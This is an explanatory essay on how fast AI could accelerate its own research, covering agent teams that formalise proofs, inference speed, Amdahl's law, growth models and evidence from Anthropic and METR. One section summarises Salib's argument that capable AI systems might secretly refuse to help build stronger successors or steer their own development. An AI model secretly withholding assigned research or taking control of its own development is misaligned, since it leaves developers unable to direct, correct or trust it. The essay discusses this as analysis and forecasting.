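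In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had completed the first proof in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents wrote the computer-checked version in 11 days under one researcher. In November Axiom followed with a formalisation of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on modern algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the formalisation is about 16 million lines long.

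Formalisation suits large teams because a long proof consists of many smaller results, each with an exact statement. An agent can use another agent's result after reading only the statement, even before anyone has proved it, so the two can work at the same time. A manager can give each result to a different agent, which prevents most duplication. The kernel rejects a faulty proof even if all the copies make the same mistake and agree that the proof is correct. People still have to make sure that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, because the kernel checks only that the conclusions follow from them.

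Most AI research has no kernel to test, so researchers judge a new training method by a score that varies from run to run. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests were worse than human experts at telling real improvements from luck. A million copies would produce far more lucky results. Repeating the promising experiments would rule out most of those results, but it would use more of the computing power that runs the copies.

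Some parts of the work are much easier to check, as a proof is. A copy that rewrites a program to run faster can compare the outputs of the old and new versions in seconds, so thousands of copies could try different rewrites and keep the fastest one whose outputs match. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new line of research will produce useful results, and asking a million copies of one model for their opinion may be little better than asking five.

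## How much faster machines think

Copying a model adds more copies to do the work but does not make any of them faster. A mind's clock speed is how fast it takes successive steps, which for a language model is roughly the number of tokens that one stream produces per second. The measured speed advantage of machines over people is far smaller than the factor of millions suggested by comparing the parts of brains and computers.

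### Neurons and chips

Bostrom gives the usual comparison in a passage reprinted by AI Impacts. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a 2-gigahertz processor ticks 2 billion times per second, or 10 million times as often. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second. Processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

Nerve signals are slow because they depend on the movement of chemicals. Sodium ions have to drift into a nerve fibre to carry a pulse along it, and chemical messengers then take 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross the gap to the next neuron. *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* argues that people could hardly overcome these limits without a major redesign of neurons. Choosing among embryos wouldn't overcome them, since all embryos grow the same kind of neuron.

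Neither ratio measures how much faster a machine thinks, because a processor does very little in one tick. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations for each token. A circuit that did 2 billion operations per second, one at a time, would take 70 seconds to produce one token, far longer than a person takes to say a word. Chips are fast enough only because they do a huge number of operations at once, as brains do.

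Counting sequential steps is more informative. Bostrom estimates that a brain can't perform many more than a hundred of them per second. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer needs four large multiplications in sequence, which makes 320 steps per token. At 234 tokens per second, close to the most that standard chips from 2022 could achieve, the model performs about 75,000 sequential steps per second. That is about 750 times the brain's rate, though a step in a model and a step in a brain don't accomplish the same amount.

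### What limits a single stream

A brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself. A conventional AI chip keeps a model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them again for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works out what this means for a 70-billion-weight model on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. The chip reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, so a single stream can't exceed

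2,000 / 140 = 14.3 tokens per second.

The arithmetic is so quick by comparison that the chip spends 99.4% of its time waiting for memory. (The example is simplified, since one A100 can't hold 140 gigabytes.)

Storing the weights less precisely, in 4 bits each instead of 16, makes the limit four times as high. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a current phone could run a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights at up to 19 tokens per second.

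Developers can also divide the weights among several chips, each of which reads only its own share. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer the more chips there are. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derived a formula for the best compromise. For Llama 3 70B on *n* of Nvidia's H100 chips, the time per token in milliseconds is about

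42/*n* + 0.64 × (√*n* − 1).

The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the delay between chips. One chip would generate about 24 tokens per second and 26 chips about 234, but 100 chips only about 160. Larger models are slower even with the best number of chips. As a rule of thumb, a conventional model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

The speed of light accounts for little of these delays. Erdil allows one microsecond for a message between neighbouring chips. Light travels 300 metres in that time, but the chips are usually no more than a few metres apart, so handling the message takes up nearly all of the microsecond.

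Some providers save time by guessing ahead. A small model proposes the next five tokens, and the large model checks all five in one run and keeps those before the first mistake. This typically makes a stream two or three times as fast. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) derives limits on the gain. Without guessing, each token takes its own run, one after another, so a model that can check *P* tokens at once can be at most *P* times as fast.

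The chip company Cerebras puts memory beside the processing cores, on a chip the size of a silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) gives the chip's total memory speed as 21 million gigabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs at most 14 times as fast on these chips as in OpenAI's standard service. *LIMINAL* (2025), which modelled conventional systems, helps explain why the gain is so much smaller. In its models, doubling or quadrupling memory speed helped a great deal, but beyond that, delays between chips took up a growing share of the time.

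### Fast streams and cheap bulk output

A chip can use each weight it fetches for many streams. On the A100, about 156 streams could share each reading of the weights before the arithmetic became the slower step. Each stream would still produce 14 tokens per second, for a total of about 2,200, at almost the same cost as running one stream. In practice, the chip also has to read each stream's working state, which lowers both rates.

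To make each stream faster, a provider has to use more chips or put fewer streams in a batch, so each token requires more hardware. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes how human users' expectation of quick responses limits batch sizes and leaves chips partly idle. A provider can use larger batches when nobody is waiting for the output.

OpenAI charges more for faster output. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a million output tokens cost $20 in batch jobs, $40 in the standard service, $80 in fast mode and $120 in the fastest mode, Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March 2027. For the same money, a customer can therefore buy six times as much batch output as Ultrafast output now, and twelve times as much from March 2027.

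Moderate speedups have become cheaper. Willison (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was charging six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a newer model can run at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the normal price.

### Tokens per second and human speed

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's ordinary speed at 45 to 49 tokens per second, depending on reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, ran at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the speed of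 the median provider.

The table converts human speeds to tokens at about 1.3 tokens per word and shows how long 100,000 words, a fairly long book, would take at each speed.

| | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Person talking (160 words per minute) | 3.5 | 10 hours |
| Person reading silently (about 240) | 5.2 | 7 hours |
| Person thinking (Epoch AI's assumption of 380) | 8.3 | 4.4 hours |
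| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service | 47 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 376 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 3 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 2 minutes |

An ordinary stream is therefore nearly six times as fast as human thought, and a GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast stream is up to 90 times as fast. The models' speeds are for writing, and they read much faster because they process many tokens at a time. The A100 that writes 14 tokens per second could read at most about 2,200 per second, so it could read the book in about a minute.

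The amount of thought a token represents varies. At 47 tokens per second, GPT-5 would need between 35 minutes and 6 hours to write, in sequence, the tokens it typically used on METR's tasks that take people an hour. So even a model that writes much faster than the speed of human thought can take longer than a person to finish a task. At 750 tokens per second, the same work would take between 2 and 22 minutes.

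The number of tokens also depends on the model and its settings. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum effort, although it produced tokens at nearly the same rate. A better model may need fewer tokens, as OpenAI reports for its newest models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The time to finish a whole task is therefore a better measure than tokens per second. In simulated office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

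### Work that extra copies cannot shorten

A company can often get an answer sooner by running more copies of an AI. Suppose one of the last 1,000 changes to a program broke it. One copy can find the faulty change in ten tests by checking the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the fault, and so on. With 1,000 copies, the company could test every version at once and finish in the time of a single test.

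In other problems, each step needs the result of the one before. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle of this kind that he expected to take about 35 years. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides the result by a fixed number of about 600 digits and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, and so on about 80 trillion times. Without the secret factors of the 600-digit number, the only known way to get the last remainder is to calculate all the earlier ones, so a million computers would finish no sooner than one. Faster computers do help. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing, and a team with specialised hardware needed only about two months.

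When each idea in a long chain of reasoning depends on the last, copies can explore different chains, but only faster thinking finishes a particular chain sooner. Most research combines work that can be divided among copies with work that must be done in sequence, so faster thinking can make up for some of the limits on what a million copies can do.

### The parts that do not speed up

By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a project becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

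1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A project might take 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for a laboratory. If the thinking and programming ran 50 times as fast, they would take 1.8 days. The whole project would then take 11.8 days, making it about 8.5 times as fast. Running the thinking and programming 1,000 times as fast would save less than two more days.

| Share of the project that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
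|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |

Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast produces tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If token production was 14 times as fast throughout these tasks, Amdahl's law implies that the standard service spent about 88% of its time producing tokens and 12% on everything else, such as waiting for tools. Even infinitely fast token production would then speed up these tasks by a factor of less than nine. On hard exam questions, which need little besides reasoning, the model was 6.9 times as fast.

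By the same formula, Yudkowsky's guess that thinking 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research 50 times implies that thinking takes up about 98% of research time. That share seems too high for research that depends on training runs lasting weeks.

Faster thought can shorten reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write answers before the training system can reward them. It doesn't shorten a training run in which the model learns to predict existing text. It also speeds up analysis between experiments. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the company's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and they now expect to fit several rounds into a working day.

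Laboratory work in biology is harder to speed up. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, moving a small sample of each into a fresh flask every day. In 2003 one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along. Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen samples and found that the change needed a rare mutation and that other mutations had to come before it. A scientist who thought 50 times as fast would still have waited 15 years. Thousands of extra flasks might have shortened the wait, but the mutations would still have had to occur in the right order.

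Construction also takes time, however quickly the architects finish the plans. Concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, and a chip factory usually takes years to build. Robots might speed up some of this work, but building them would take time too.

Human approval can become the slowest step. When one of OpenAI's systems fails, engineers use the fast model to read logs and help prepare a repair, but they still decide whether to deploy it. If the model needs ten minutes to prepare a repair and an engineer needs twenty to review it, a model 14 times as fast reduces the total from 30 minutes to about 21. The company could then save much more time by skipping the review than by using an even faster model, so faster models increase the temptation to skip human review.

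A fast research group can work on other projects while it waits, so with enough laboratories and computers, its total output can rise by more than Amdahl's law implies.

### Whether a faster mind is a smarter one

Chiang objects to arguments from speed on the grounds that speeding up a mind without improving its quality doesn't make it smarter. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years. A reader of *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* pointed out that gorillas' brains have the same speed limits as ours, so speed can't explain why people are more intelligent.

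Chiang is right that speed and quality are different, and AI companies treat them separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the fast version of Claude is the same model and gives answers of identical quality, whereas reducing the model's effort saves time but may make its answers worse on complex tasks.

When there is a deadline, though, a faster model can give better answers. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort and 57 at maximum effort, which takes about six times as long. If the model ran six times as fast, a user who could wait only three minutes would get the maximum-effort answer. The gains from more effort level off. Two of the middle settings score 55, although one uses about a quarter more tokens than the other.

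Many hard problems also need a lot of thought from someone who is already good enough to solve them. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, before he announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician with his ability who thought 50 times as fast could have done the same work in about 51 days. In a year, ten such people would do 500 person-years of thinking. They could read everything written in their field, follow up ideas that looked unpromising and check one another's work line by line. They would probably make rapid progress in mathematics, theory and software, where they could test most of their ideas by thinking or by running a quick program. But they would still have to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year drug trial, and they might never find an idea that was beyond all of them.

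Another reader of the essay on diffusion thought that greater serial speed would be more than enough for AI to surpass people. On this view, the first AI systems as capable as people could develop into an "ancient" civilisation within a few years as hardware improved. Present speeds are much too slow for that. At 90 times human speed, a thousand years of thinking would take 11 years.

Running an AI model at 50 times human speed for a year would be equivalent to giving a human researcher 50 years only if the model could learn lastingly from its own work. Over 50 years, human researchers learn from their mistakes and train successors, but a present-day model can build on its earlier work only through its notes and other text.

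## When improvements feed the next improvement

AI systems now do part of the research on AI, so an improvement in them can help produce the next one. Enhanced people could also improve enhancement methods once they had grown up. Economists have a model of research that covers both cases.

### One model for people and machines

Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues both build on an equation from the economist Charles Jones. One way to write it is

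growth rate of technology = δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as how much useful work a model does with a given amount of computing. *R* is research effort, λ is the duplication penalty and δ is a constant. The new quantity, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same research effort improves it half as fast in percentage terms.

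In industries from farming to computer chips, steady growth has required more and more researchers, because products such as crops can't do the research that improves them. AI can do research on AI, so suppose it does all of that research, running on a fixed set of chips. If a new model is twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many copies, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and it rises over time if λ is greater than β.

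With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, each doubling of technology takes 16% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight and a half. With β at 1, each doubling takes 41% longer, so the first three take a year, 17 months and two years. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up because AI improves AI, even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of hardware.

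The equation assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, researchers have to finish an improvement before they can use it, and the time this takes is the cycle time. If the cycle time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, but each cycle can still bring a larger gain than the last.

| | Enhanced people | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Rises as enhanced children grow up and choose research | Rises with efficiency, the number of chips and the share of research that AI can do |
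| Duplicated work | Less, because people differ | More, because copies share blind spots |
| Harder ideas | Polygenic scores may already be close to the limit for common variants | Developers have already made some easy gains, such as removing repeated text from training data |
| Cycle time | Two decades or more | Months |

A hypothetical example shows how slow the human feedback would be. Suppose 10,000 researchers work on enhancement, and 1,000 enhanced children are born each year who all join the field at 25 and do twice as much research as an ordinary person. Nothing changes for 25 years. The first group then raises research effort by 20%, which speeds up progress by about 10% if λ is 0.5. After ten such groups have joined, effort has tripled and progress is 1.7 times as fast. Children enhanced using these researchers' discoveries would need another 25 years to grow up. The example also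 greatly overstates the effect, since few of the children would choose this career.

Biological enhancement can still improve quickly without any feedback. Between 2019 and 2026, the estimated gain from choosing among embryos rose from about 2.5 IQ points to about 7, if Herasight's figures are right. Researchers achieved that with larger databases and better statistics, without help from any enhanced person. AI might speed up such work further, but the feedback would then come from improvements in AI rather than in people.

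For AI, research effort can grow much faster than any human population. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and Tadepalli's central estimate is that models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. A developer with a constant share of the chips could therefore run about eight times as many copies of a model at a given level of capability each year. Developers can also move chips from other uses to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

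### How much one better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

The figure follows from two rough estimates. The first is that one more point has typically required about 15% more training compute, which is assumed to have the same effect as 15% more efficient algorithms. The second is that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Keeping up the same growth rate once algorithms are 15% more efficient therefore takes about 15% more research effort. If the better model provides more than that by itself, growth speeds up.

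Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave no help at the start of that period, the average gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The gain in researchers' productivity also overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research depends on computing power as well as labour.

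But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose that AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, then raised that to 4 times over the last six. The average gain is still 9% per point, but each of the last six points brought about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

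Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration, either. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check until little is left to improve. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In that case, a developer with better algorithms but no additional chips would soon stop making progress.

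### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI can help AI research. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of artificial researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

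For each, he estimated a return, the number of doublings produced by one doubling of all the research done so far. Progress speeds up in the long run only if both returns are above 1. He put the return on efficiency at 1.07, because models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold.

Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After subtracting the part of the trend due to more computing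 power, he estimated a return of 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and in 49% of them both returns were above 1. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast models become more efficient. The published estimates used in the simulations range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it sustained itself in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

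Being just above the threshold rather than just below it also makes less difference than the word "explosion" suggests. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 eventually makes the growth rate about 5% higher with each doubling of cumulative research, while a return of 0.99 makes it about 1% lower. The two would be hard to tell apart for several doublings.

The capability estimate may be too high, since METR's tasks have clearer goals than much research. An AI system that can finish a 20-hour programming job may still fail at a 20-minute task such as choosing a good research question. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to study, except as a gain in efficiency. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

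### Whether more thought can replace more computing

A laboratory with a million artificial researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the companies' spending changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries.

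If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing eventually limits what any number of researchers can achieve. At 0, adding researchers without adding computing achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing by the amount of calculation available for research. The companies' largest models were also growing, so a test close to full size needed more and more calculation. When they counted how many such tests a company could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The first result leaves an explosion driven by software alone possible, but they consider one fairly implausible under the second.

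Neither result is strong evidence. The researchers had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so the ratio is uncertain even for a single year.

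Better choices of experiments can replace some of the computing that AI research needs, but probably not all of it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human experts with less than half as much computing. But those experiments were small, and their results might not hold in a full-sized model. If only a full-sized training run can answer a question, even a cleverer researcher has to wait for the run to finish.

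### Time horizons

The models that Kwa and colleagues studied had improved quickly, and the pace has since increased. Tadepalli reports that METR put the doubling time of the horizon at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and at 131 days for the period since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months. The annual growth factor is

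2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

compared with less than 4 for the trend since 2019. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

The trend seems reliable even though individual horizons are not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent timing error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

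A model with a time horizon ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as capable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. On the time-horizon scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one week to two. This makes it hard to say whether general capability is accelerating, because a curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another.

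Performance also depends on whether success is easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop that might follow, in which AI becomes much better at programming, mathematics and running experiments without becoming equally good at everything else.

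### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Developers have also been adding chips and staff, so longer horizons alone are not evidence of feedback. More direct evidence comes from how the laboratories work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

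Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each line still required as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that they spend less time on other work per line, perhaps because AI does some of that too. They may also be writing code that wouldn't have been worth the trouble before. One reader remarked that a company can test far more product ideas than before and still find good ones no more often.

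Claude has also become better at research with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Part of the 52-fold gain must come from removing inefficiencies in the original program, so developers can't expect to repeat it there.

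A more open-ended project tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

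Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This shows improvement between models, but not that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when a person had gone wrong. Favaro and Clark think people are still much better at choosing goals, but argue that most progress in AI is incremental and doesn't need brilliant new ideas.

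The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

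The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The wording of public statements also matters when an estimate is so close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

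A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs. If each used to contribute one unit a year, progress was two units. Doubling it to four, while training runs grow at the old pace, requires three units from algorithms.
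2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps rising.

These numbers depend on how much algorithms used to contribute. If they provided three units out of every four, doubling progress to eight would require seven units from them, so they would have to improve only 2.3 times as fast. That would take about 5.4 times as much labour instead of nine. Cotra's range for the second step is about four to nine times. Her guess for the present is about ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. That agreement is only modest support, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) earlier reviewed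 a survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

If AI did cause most of the doubling, labour can replace computing to some extent, which counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's results. But the acceleration might not sustain itself, because automating a large part of the work could double the rate of progress once and leave it there. If easy ideas run out at the same time, AI could contribute a great deal without making progress any faster. Showing that the acceleration sustains itself would require the rate to keep rising without extra chips or staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it significant that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic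 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself

All these models assume that AI systems will do the research if they can. The law professor Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a capable AI system would have the same reason as people to avoid building a stronger one. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a system with goals would act.

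Suppose an AI system whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable system to collect steel. The new system might take apart the old one's hardware for its steel. Giving the new system the paper-clip goal may not help. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, they compete for the same materials, and the stronger one wins. Even if both have exactly the same final goal, the new system may, as it learns, develop other aims that its maker can't predict.

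Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and making a stronger system share their goals. A system that can improve itself but doesn't recognise the danger might go ahead. One that does recognise it would wait until it could make the stronger system share its goals. Salib expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be waiting in this way, because people of ordinary intelligence can understand the danger but have not solved the problem of passing on their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near the human level, if the decision belongs to the AI systems.

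At present, AI developers decide what to train and assign parts of the work to AI. They can retrain or replace a system that does the work badly. Salib accepts that people might build dangerous AI without any help from AI systems. His argument therefore applies mainly to systems that control their own development, or that can secretly refuse to help.

Competition could also push AI systems to improve themselves even if each would prefer not to, as it does with companies. Drawing on research in game theory, Salib replies that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people. Cooperation between systems from rival developers is much less certain.

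Another reply is that some improvements don't change a system's goals. An AI system could make its code run faster, or obtain more chips and run more copies of itself, with less risk of creating a rival than training a new mind would carry. These gains would be enough to speed up research. Salib's argument also applies to some degree to people, since parents can't be sure that much cleverer children will share their aims. Most parents accept that risk, and children usually can't overpower everyone else.

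### Faster than biology without an explosion

Short cycles make progress faster, but they don't determine whether it accelerates. If each round of improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total gain has the same limit whether a round takes a month or a generation. An AI system with monthly rounds would just approach that limit sooner. Predicting an explosion requires showing that the returns to research stay high enough, and the evidence on that is mixed.

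AI can outpace biological enhancement even if it never reaches that threshold. In the slowing example from earlier, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, each doubling of technology takes 41% longer than the last, but the first four still take only about seven years. After 25 years, AI technology would be almost 130 times as good as at the start, while the first children from a new method of enhancement would only just be starting work.

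The result would be similar if progress slowed much more steeply. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took three times as long as the last, AI would still have doubled three times after 13 years. So diminishing returns alone are not enough to produce parity per year between AI and human minds. Parity would require AI progress to nearly stop while biological methods kept improving, for instance because AI had reached a ceiling not far above present models or because developers had agreed to stop.

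## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

If a couple chooses an embryo in December 2026 and the pregnancy goes well, their child would be born around September 2027 and finish school in about 2045. In 2052 the child would turn 25, a usual age for starting a research career. Choosing among ten embryos would also add only about seven IQ points.

Methods with larger gains would take longer, because laboratories still can't make usable human eggs or sperm from other cells. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might be dangerous, and its readers also discuss when HIA might arrive. One participant estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong germline methods technically possible within five to ten years. The first children would then turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. Another guessed about 50 years, because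 he expected that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tried for gains of even 20 or 30 points.

### When AI might outperform the best researchers

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

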